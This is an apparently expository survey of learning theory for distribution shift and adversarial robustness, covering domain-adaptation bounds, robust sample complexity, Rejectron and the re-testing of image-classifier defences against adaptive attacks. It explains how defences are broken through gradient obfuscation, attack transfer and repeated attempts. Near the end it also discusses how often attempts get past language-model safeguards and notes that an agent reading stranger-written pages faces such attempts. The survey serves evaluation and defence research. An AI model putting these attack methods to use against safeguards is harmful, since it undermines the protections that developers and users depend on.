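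Most classes of classifiers are infinite, so theorists replace the number of candidates with the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. For example, one class contains all classifiers that label points on a line "cow" inside some interval and "horse" outside it. Two points can get all four combinations of labels, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

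A class of classifiers is learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension V is finite, and the learner can simply pick the classifier with the lowest training error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) start from this classical result in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. If some classifier in the class is perfect, n examples reduce the error to about V/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

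The calculation with 2,000 photographs assumed that the classifier would be used on pictures from the same source as its training data, and a natural shift breaks that assumption. An attack can occur without any change in the source, but the classifier then makes an error on a picture if it is wrong anywhere in that picture's perturbation set. Even when a class of classifiers has a VC dimension of 1, these errors can form extremely complicated patterns.

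### A shift needs a link between the two sources

Suppose an unfamiliar breed of animal lives only on the coast, and all the training photographs come from inland. The breed could be a kind of cow or a kind of horse, but the training photographs are the same either way, so the learner produces the same classifier. Its error rates on the breed in the two cases sum to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the impossibility result that a learner with data only from the source cannot guarantee a low error on both target problems.

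Any guarantee therefore has to assume some connection between the source (the training distribution) and the target (the one in use). The best-known bound is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in a class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target.
- D is the discrepancy. Take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. D is the largest such difference for any pair.
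- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Call that classifier h*.

The proof compares h with h* in three steps.

1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two source errors added together.

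Suppose H contains only two classifiers. One responds to an animal's shape and is always right, so λ is zero. The other responds to grass. They disagree on 2% of the inland photographs and 60% of the coastal ones, so D is 58 points. For the grass classifier, the bound is 2 + 58 + 0 = 60%, which is its error on the coast. For the shape classifier, the bound is 58%, although it makes no errors there. The bound has to hold for every pair of classifiers that disagree this much, so it can be very loose for a good classifier.

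A developer can estimate D without labels by training a model to tell source photographs from target ones. This takes a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled photographs of each kind, the correction for sampling error alone adds about 20 points to the bound. λ is a bigger problem because estimating it takes target labels, which the developer usually lacks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists many later bounds that use other measures of discrepancy, and most of them also contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

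Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even if the correct label for any given picture never changes, neither a small λ nor a small discrepancy guarantees success without the other. For example, if the shape and grass classifiers agreed on every inland photograph, λ would still be zero, but nothing in the training data would favour shape.

Some stronger assumptions make learning possible, though it can still take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. In some of these settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled pictures from the target, and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual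 way.

### Robust learning can take more examples

In a bounded attack, every attacked image is within ε of an ordinary one, so the threat model specifies how test inputs relate to the training data. Learning is therefore possible in principle, but it can require many more examples.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies inputs that are lists of d numbers. Cow inputs average θ, a list the learner doesn't know, and horse inputs average −θ. Each number varies around its average with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ.

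Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner with a single labelled example of a cow can use its numbers as weights. It multiplies each number in a new input by the matching weight, adds the products, and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. The sum for a new cow averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

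An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 defeats the classifier just as reliably. The weights have an average absolute size of about 4.1, so moving each number in the harmful direction lowers the sum by about 20,300, which brings a typical cow's sum to −10,300. The weights are mostly noise, which largely cancels on a clean input, but the attacker can exploit every weight. If the learner averages ten labelled examples, the noise in the weights shrinks and the same attack lowers the sum by only about 7,500. The classifier then gets more than 99% of attacked inputs right.

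Schmidt and colleagues prove the general pattern for noise that grows in proportion to d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, one example is still enough for a clean error rate of 1%. For a robust error rate of 1%, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, once ε is large enough for one example to fail. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant, no algorithm does appreciably better on average than always answering "cow", which is right half the time. Robust learning therefore takes roughly ten times as many examples when the input has 100 times as many numbers and ε stays the same.

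The proof of the lower bound starts with z, the learner's best estimate of θ after seeing the training examples. The attacker subtracts z from every cow and adds it to every horse. Given only the training examples, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. With few examples, z is close enough to zero to stay within the attacker's limit.

This attack uses one perturbation for all cows and its opposite for all horses, regardless of which classifier the learner chose. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also applies to a worst-case distribution shift that moves each class's average by up to ε in every input number. In this example, the extra data is needed to prepare for the worst direction, even if nobody examines the model.

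The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. In a second case, every number in the input is either +1 or −1. The learner can round each number to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and building a similar rounding step into networks greatly reduced the number of examples they needed. The step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network on that dataset fitted the whole training set under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test pictures.

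The additional examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into ordinary error and instability under perturbation. Measuring instability doesn't require the correct answer, so unlabelled pictures can help reduce it. But more data may not close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove for similar simple distributions that extra data can widen it, at least for a while.

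### How robust training error can mislead

Schmidt and colleagues assumed a particular kind of distribution. Montasser and colleagues instead looked for a guarantee that holds for every distribution and every perturbation set, as the standard guarantee for clean inputs holds for every distribution. They proved that choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set, as adversarial training tries to do, can fail even when the class of classifiers has a VC dimension of 1.

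A version of their construction uses 300 photographs of cows whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 correctly, but for each of exactly 100 of them, it labels one altered version "horse". There is a classifier for every choice of 100 photographs, and no two classifiers mislabel the same altered version. Only 200 of the photographs occur in use, all equally often, and the developer doesn't know which. The classifier that mislabels only altered versions of the other 100 is perfectly robust in use.

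Suppose the training set contains 100 different photographs. Many classifiers have no flaws near any of these, so their robust training error is zero. But each has flaws near 100 of the remaining 200 photographs. The photographs that occur in use are the 100 from training and half of the remaining 200. The developer can't tell which half, so the chosen classifier will on average have flaws near 50 of the 200 photographs in use, a robust error rate of 25%. Any other rule for picking a classifier from this class has the same problem.

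The VC dimension stays at 1 because the flaws never coincide, so no two points can receive every combination of labels. But any 100 of the 300 photographs can be the vulnerable ones, so the class can produce a huge variety of robust errors on them. With more training photographs, the developer would eventually learn which 200 matter. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine ever larger groups of photographs into a single class, so that no fixed number of examples suffices for every distribution.

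The remedy is to let the learner output a classifier from outside the class, which theorists call improper learning. In the example, a majority vote of any three classifiers is perfectly robust, because no two of them are wrong at the same point. Montasser and colleagues prove that a more elaborate vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension.

1. Train robust classifiers from the class on many small subsets of the training set.
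2. Use boosting, a method that repeatedly gives more weight to the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong, to choose classifiers whose majority vote is right on every permitted version of every training picture.
3. Keep the vote small enough that a limited number of training examples determines it completely. A classifier that depends on few examples but fits all the others is unlikely to have done so by luck, so its robust error on new pictures is also low.

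This can take a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, though some classes, including linear classifiers, need far fewer. The guarantee is also relative to the class, so if no classifier in the class is robust on the real data, the vote may not be robust either.

The large gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10 is the kind of failure that these results allow, and ordinary VC theory does not predict it. But the results don't show that adversarial training fails on real networks for the same reason, because the flaws in the construction are single points placed by hand.

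### Tolerating a small share of the perturbations

Random perturbations would almost never find flaws that are single points, which suggests asking for probabilistic robustness rather than robustness to every perturbation. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count a picture as an error only if more than a share ρ of random perturbations cause a mistake. With ρ = 0.01, for example, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of the perturbations.

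They prove that this can reduce the number of examples needed to that of ordinary learning. For any ρ₀ between 0 and ½, there is a class that takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ₀) to learn with ρ = 0, but only a constant number with any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, as in ordinary learning. The random perturbations must cover the whole perturbation set, and no single perturbation may have positive probability.

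Because the class is constructed to fit ρ₀, the result shows only that such learning problems exist, not that a developer with a given class of networks will need fewer examples. Both the paper's introduction and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) state the reduction in examples without these qualifications.

Robey and colleagues also studied clean accuracy for two Gaussian classes under ℓ2 perturbations. For any fixed ρ above zero, the loss of clean accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, whereas the loss from requiring full robustness does not vanish. This happens for the same reason that random noise does less harm than an attack of the same size.

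In experiments on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, they compared their method with ordinary and adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method gives the best results against random perturbations and keeps nearly all the clean accuracy, but it offers no protection against PGD.

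### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Unlike the results above, *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for any test inputs, whether they come from an arbitrary shift or from an attacker who can change inputs without limit. It also lets the learner abstain on some inputs and see the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before deciding which to reject.

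The learner needs to be able to abstain, and it needs to see the batch of test inputs before deciding when to do so. A learner that must answer every input can be wrong on every photograph of an unfamiliar breed. One that decides in advance when to abstain will usually still accept some input that it gets wrong, and an attacker who finds such an input can submit thousands of near-copies. If the learner sees the batch first, those near-copies form a suspicious cluster.

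To see how the method works, suppose inputs are points on a line, positive inside an unknown interval and negative outside it. If the training set has positive examples from 3 to 7 and the nearest negative ones are at 1 and 9, the interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 7 and 9. A learner that declines to label inputs in those two gaps makes no errors.

The problem is harder when the training set has no positive examples, because the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. Suppose there are 10,000 training points and 10,000 test inputs. The learner rejects every gap that contains more than 100 test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1% of the test inputs. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each, so if all the gaps are about equally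 likely under the training distribution, the learner rejects less than about 1% of future inputs from that distribution.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class with a finite VC dimension.

1. Train a classifier h in the ordinary way.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
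3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search among the inputs that remain, and stop when no such classifier exists.

The true labelling rule agrees with h on the training inputs. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind the algorithm looks for in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. So h is wrong on at most that share. The search ends within 1/ε rounds because each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs.

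Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner accepts and gets wrong only a small share of the test inputs, and also rejects only a small share of fresh inputs from the training distribution. With n training and n test inputs, both shares are at most about √(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. These bounds hold even if the attacker knows h, the training data, the true rule and the algorithm. The attacker chooses the test inputs after the learner has trained h, but the learner sees those inputs before deciding which to reject.

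The share of test inputs the learner rejects has no such limit. If an attacker replaces the whole batch, or a new camera changes every picture, rejecting everything may be the right response. The rejection rate on the test inputs is at most the rate on training-like inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any single event under the two distributions.

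Learning to handle shifted or attacked inputs also takes more examples than ordinary learning. Ordinary learning has an error of about V/n, so reducing it to 1% takes on the order of 100V examples. With an error of √(V/n), it takes on the order of 10,000V. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate for every class. In the interval example, lowering the limit of 100 inputs per gap would reduce the errors but allow more rejected gaps, and the two balance at a limit of about √n inputs.

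The guarantee also assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class and stays the same. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η on both the training and test distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%. Needing a batch of test inputs also rules out some uses, since a car can't wait to see 10,000 more road signs before classifying the current one.

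Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained on eight lower-case letters, then built a test set in which half the inputs were near-copies of eight letters that a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, an existing method that chooses when to abstain without looking at the test inputs, had an error rate of 76.78% on this set. A model trained to tell training inputs from test inputs rejected most of the near-copies and few ordinary letters. This attack was easy to spot, and a more varied one would be a harder test.

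Rejectron is efficient only if the learner can find the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, including one with contradictory labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that this is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. Kalai and Kanade, in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), reduced the requirement to a learner that copes with noise in only one of the two labels, and proved that this problem is equivalent to learning under arbitrary covariate shift. Goel, Shetty and colleagues, in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), removed the need for such a learner in some cases. Their algorithms are efficient for classes such as decision trees and intersections of halfspaces, but they require training inputs that, unlike photographs, follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian.

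## Why do defences that pass fixed tests fail against an attacker who adapts?

Rejectron decides which test inputs to reject after the attacker has chosen them, whereas most published defences for image classifiers are fixed before the attacker acts. Their designers test them against some existing attacks and report how many images they still classify correctly. Anyone who reads the paper can then design an attack for that defence, and such attacks have often reduced the reported accuracy to almost zero.

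### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 7,000 of 10,000 foggy photographs chosen at random from one source. Its accuracy on foggy photographs from that source is then 70%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Testing four times as many photographs would halve the margin.

Now suppose PGD, the standard gradient attack, fails on 7,000 of 10,000 pictures. The margin of error is again 0.9 points, but it only describes how PGD would do on other pictures from the same source. PGD is not a random draw from all possible attacks, so even testing it on a million pictures would not measure how the defence does against an attack nobody has tried. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, and nobody can calculate from the test alone how much lower the true figure is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye,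 Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does.

Mistakes in such a test, such as a bug in the attack, also tend to make the defence look good, so its developers have less reason to look for them. In an ordinary accuracy test, developers often go looking for a bug because it has made their classifier look bad.

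Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack allowed, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how far that bound can fall. The paper re-tested a group of CIFAR-10 networks that vote together and were trained to make different mistakes. The designers of these networks had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. Taking larger steps in the same kind of attack reduced this to 26%, running the search for longer reduced it to 10%, and repeating the search from new starting points reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

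### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD follows a network's slopes, so a defence can stop it by making the slopes useless, even if it leaves every error in place. Multiplying all of the network's scores by 100 can do this. No label changes, because the highest score is still the highest. Suppose the original scores were 5 for "cow" and 0 for "horse". The network's probability for "cow" was 99.3%, and the slope of the usual loss was proportional to the remaining 0.7%. With scores of 500 and 0, the remainder is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which computers normally round to zero in this calculation, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

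Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and a gradient attack that used the usual loss lowered it only to 79.67%. An attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%. (The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so their own test had largely avoided the trap.)

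Athalye and colleagues call the general problem obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. A defence may contain a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so the slope differs on each run. Or it may pass the picture through so many stages of calculation that the slope shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Once they approximated the missing gradients, six of these defences had accuracies between 0% and 9% under attack. The seventh kept 55%, on the easier MNIST digits. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, which does not depend on hiding gradients. Mądry and colleagues' version had 47%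 accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and the attacks did not contradict the results reported in its paper.

The same study lists five warning signs of hidden gradients, any of which can discredit a test result. One is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should be able to fool any classifier, so the failure must come from the attack. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, as the original study had said, so their absence can't confirm a test result.

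### Thirteen defences, then more than fifty models

Designers responded to these failures by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers did this in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got past all thirteen. These are four of their results on CIFAR-10.

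| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that keep only their largest values, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Many networks combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending each picture with others before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% |

In the last row, the network behind the defence had 42.5% accuracy under attack without any blending. In its original evaluation, the defence had 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the blending and about 57% against one who did. Nearly all of that apparent gain came from attacks that handled the blending badly. In the first row, the added layers made the defence weaker, because adversarial training alone would have kept far more than 0.16% accuracy.

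The designers had mostly reused adaptive attacks that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing them enough to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. They claim that the evidence for the defences was worthless, but don't say the same of the ideas behind them.

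Croce and Hein instead built a test, AutoAttack, that needs no adjustment. It runs four different attacks, because any single attack can make a network look far more robust than it is, and counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0.00% under the second.

They ran it on 49 networks without random components, and in all but one case the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. But the median drop was only about 4 points, and Mądry and colleagues' network lost 3. Most of the reported figures were therefore somewhat too high, and a minority were far too high. Randomised defences did worse, with seven of the nine losing more than 10 points.

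*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number at over fifty. These studies overlap, so their counts can't be added together. The counts also don't give a failure rate, because researchers who re-test defences often pick ones they find suspicious or interesting.

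### How researchers test defences now

Public leaderboards such as RobustBench made results easier to compare by excluding defences that are hard to test, such as those with random choices or steps without gradients. RobustBench still relies on AutoAttack, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Excluding these defences favours those whose scores researchers can trust, but an excluded defence is not necessarily weak.

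A fixed collection of attacks still gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and Croce and Hein proposed theirs, AutoAttack, as a minimum test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that assembles a separate attack for each defence from known parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong or somewhat stronger. Part of the work of adapting an attack can evidently be automated.

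Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents 51 implementations of published defences, along with the papers describing them, and measured how often the agents produced working attacks. The best agent succeeded on 21%. Another succeeded on only 13%, but on 75% of a set of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. These rates date from March 2025 and are no guide to current ones, because agents have improved so much since then.

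*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attack implementations by how well they find a model's true worst case, because a faulty attack can invalidate any robustness figure that relies on it. Measured robustness also depends on which perturbations are tested. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested leading CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of perturbation and found a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case robustness.

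Purification is the hardest kind of defence to test. A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches a classifier, often with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it in many random steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one re-evaluation that measured the accuracy of such a defence under attack at 45.83%, below earlier estimates, and another that measured only 16.8% once the researchers controlled the randomness. The second setting is harsher than many real ones, since an attacker may not know which random choices the purifier will make. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a similar test gave a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. That test used only 64 pictures, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 25% because of sampling error alone. Even at that size, it ran for two days on two powerful graphics cards.

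A certificate sometimes shows that a network's measured robust accuracy is close to its true value. AutoAttack lowered one MNIST network's accuracy to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most about 0.6 points. Few networks have such a tight proof, particularly those that classify photographs.

### A thousand attempts

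So far, an attack has meant one search for one picture, usually with full access to the network. Many real attackers can't see inside the system but can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about one in 100,000 or less. Showing this by random testing would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

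Treating an attacker's repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A classifier with no random component gives the same picture the same label every time, so submitting it again achieves nothing. Repetition can help when the classifier is random. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied mislabelled 5–10% of unaltered test pictures on each run, and a different set each time. If each submission had an independent 5% chance of being mislabelled, an attacker who submitted the same unaltered picture 14 times would have about an even chance of at least one error.

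Pictures also differ in difficulty, so the average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed. In all three cases below, a single attempt on a random picture succeeds 0.1% of the time.

| How the 0.1% arises | 1,000 attempts on one random picture | One attempt on each of 1,000 random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture gives way in 0.1% of attempts | 63% | 63% |
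| One picture in ten gives way in 1% of attempts, the rest never | 10% | 63% |
| One picture in 1,000 always gives way, the rest never | 0.1% | 63% |

The middle column applies to an attacker who must get one particular picture past the classifier. Differences in difficulty between pictures can only reduce this attacker's chance of success, because extra attempts are wasted on pictures that never fool the classifier. The right-hand column applies to the seller of live alligators, who can use any photograph of an alligator, so the differences don't matter. Real networks can fall between the first and last rows, as Engstrom's tests with ten random rotations showed.

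The formula also applies only if the attacker learns nothing from a failure. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible changes works. An attacker who guesses at random, with repeats, has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. One who avoids repeats is certain to find it by then, and needs about 500 attempts on average. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining changes, about ten attempts would be enough.

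Real classifiers often output more than a label. One of AutoAttack's four components uses only the network's scores, not its slopes, and adjusts each guess according to how the scores respond, with up to 5,000 queries per picture. It was the strongest of the four on the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. A success rate measured with unrelated random attempts can therefore greatly understate what an attacker could achieve in the same number of attempts by using earlier results to choose the next one.

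### Would three models be safer than one?

Engineers often protect a system against chance failures with spare components. If three classifiers each get 1% of pictures wrong, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one picture in a million. A majority vote fails when two or more are wrong, which happens on about three pictures in 10,000. If the classifiers have trouble with the same pictures, all three can be wrong on as many as 1% of the total, 10,000 times as many as when their errors are independent.

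Even the 1% is irrelevant against an attacker, who computes a perturbation that fools the first classifier. The relevant rate is then how often the same perturbation also fools the other two. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it requires no access to the other models.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 on a ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks.

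| Network | Plain attack | Attack designed to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 7.5% | 46.3% |

The accuracies in the right-hand column are too low for the networks to compensate much for one another's errors. The first three were right on only 2.5%, 15.4% and 16.5% of the altered pictures, so even if no two were right on the same picture, all three must have been wrong on at least 65.6% of them. Replacing one of the three with the vision transformer would help, but far less than the calculation for independent failures suggests.

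Transfer can be even more common in medical imaging. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that perturbations transferred between convolutional networks 52.8% to 95.4% of the time, depending on the dataset, and between vision transformers 84.5% to 100% of the time.

But some of these figures exaggerate how much the models share weaknesses. A change of 16 brightness steps can damage a picture enough to cause errors in any network, and the table also counts pictures that a network would have got wrong without an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only pictures that every model classified correctly and lowered the limit to 4 steps (4/255). A plain attack on a ResNet-50 then fooled three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best attack designed to transfer reached 14.3%. Transfer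 was also weak between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, at 0.4% in one direction and 5.6% in the other, even though the two networks share a design.

Attacks transferred between adversarially trained networks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. Even an attacker with full access to these networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so transferred attacks were about a fifth as successful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that networks trained for robustness become sensitive in the same places.

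Their results for purifiers are more worrying. An attack computed on the classifier alone succeeded about 16% of the time on average when one of eight purifiers was placed before the classifier. An attack computed through a ninth purifier succeeded about 79% of the time against the same eight, without any access to them. The systems all used the same classifier after the purifier, which must have helped the attack. But that can't be the whole explanation, because attacks computed through simple blurring filters succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. A developer who keeps the choice of purifier secret, or switches between several at random, may gain much less protection than one would expect from the 16% figure.

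Weak transfer also offers limited protection when an attacker can choose the picture. If each altered picture has a 2.8% chance of fooling the second model, and successes are independent, 100 pictures give a 94% chance that at least one fools it. Because transferred attacks often fail, surviving them isn't a demanding test of a defence. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

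An attacker with access to all the models doesn't need transfer. Networks that vote form one larger classifier, which the attacker can attack as a whole. Three of the thirteen defences combined networks in this way. Two are in the table of re-tested defences. The third used three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5% when Tramèr's team averaged the three outputs and attacked the average.

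### Language models are harder to test

Image classifiers are easy to evaluate this way because the limit ε defines what an attacker may do and a wrong label is easy to recognise. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on this simple problem, partly because of careless evaluation, and that language models make the problem harder. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of the perturbation set for language models, and deciding whether an attack succeeded can require judging a whole answer.

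Independent re-testing exposed most of the failures in image classification, but it may also be rarer for large language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* argues that these models are so expensive to run, and current automated attacks on them so inefficient, that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to check other people's defences. The developers themselves and official evaluators would then do much of the testing.

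If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. An agent may read thousands of web pages or messages, and each one written by a stranger can be another attempt.

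## When should a system be judged by its worst case, and when by its failure rate?

A safeguard that fails in 1% of attempts poses different risks depending on who makes the attempts. If ordinary users make them, about one in a hundred fails, and the owner can decide whether that is tolerable. If someone is trying to get past the safeguard, the 1% mainly determines how long that person has to keep trying.

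Based on this difference, Zhao considers worst-case measures appropriate for malicious contexts and security studies. A developer can use them to find out whether a harmful perturbation exists within some limit, how far away the nearest one is, or how much damage the most harmful one does. Zhao thinks they are often unnecessary in benign environments, because the risk of failure there only has to be below an acceptable threshold.

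Safety engineers already set limits on how often other equipment may fail. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software, they limit the number of failures per hour. For one that acts only when triggered, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they limit the probability of failure per demand. Probabilistic robustness is also a probability, so in principle engineers can use it in the same calculations, along with the reliability of backups and human supervisors. Finding an adversarial example within 8/255 of some picture doesn't give them a failure rate.

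Zhao admits that the calculation is hard. The random perturbations have to match the conditions in which the system is used, and nobody has a rigorous general method for turning a model's failure probability into a claim about a whole system. A benign environment can also become hostile after launch. Suppose a school uses a classifier to decide which essays need a teacher's attention. Pupils gain little by misleading it. If the school later uses the same scores to decide admissions, applicants have a reason to find out what improves their scores, and the earlier failure rate no longer applies.

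### Worst cases without an attacker

In their 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study worst cases. Only one requires a real attacker, namely that people will attack a system if they benefit from its mistakes. Their examples include malware detectors, ad-blockers and filters for sexual images. They are less sure about the often-cited example of a self-driving car that misreads a road sign, because few people would make money from it.

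*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives another reason to study worst cases, which is that random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for failures might find one. If a powerful adversary can't, that is strong evidence that a failure won't occur by chance. The paper gives the example of studying how a self-driving car copes with worst-case situations even if nobody expects an attacker to cause a crash.

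This argument gives better grounds for accepting a system than for rejecting one. If a thorough search finds no errors, the developer can stop worrying about the changes it covered, but if it finds one, the developer still doesn't know how often, if ever, that error would occur by chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, for example, failed against PGD on most pictures but almost never failed under random perturbations of the same maximum size.

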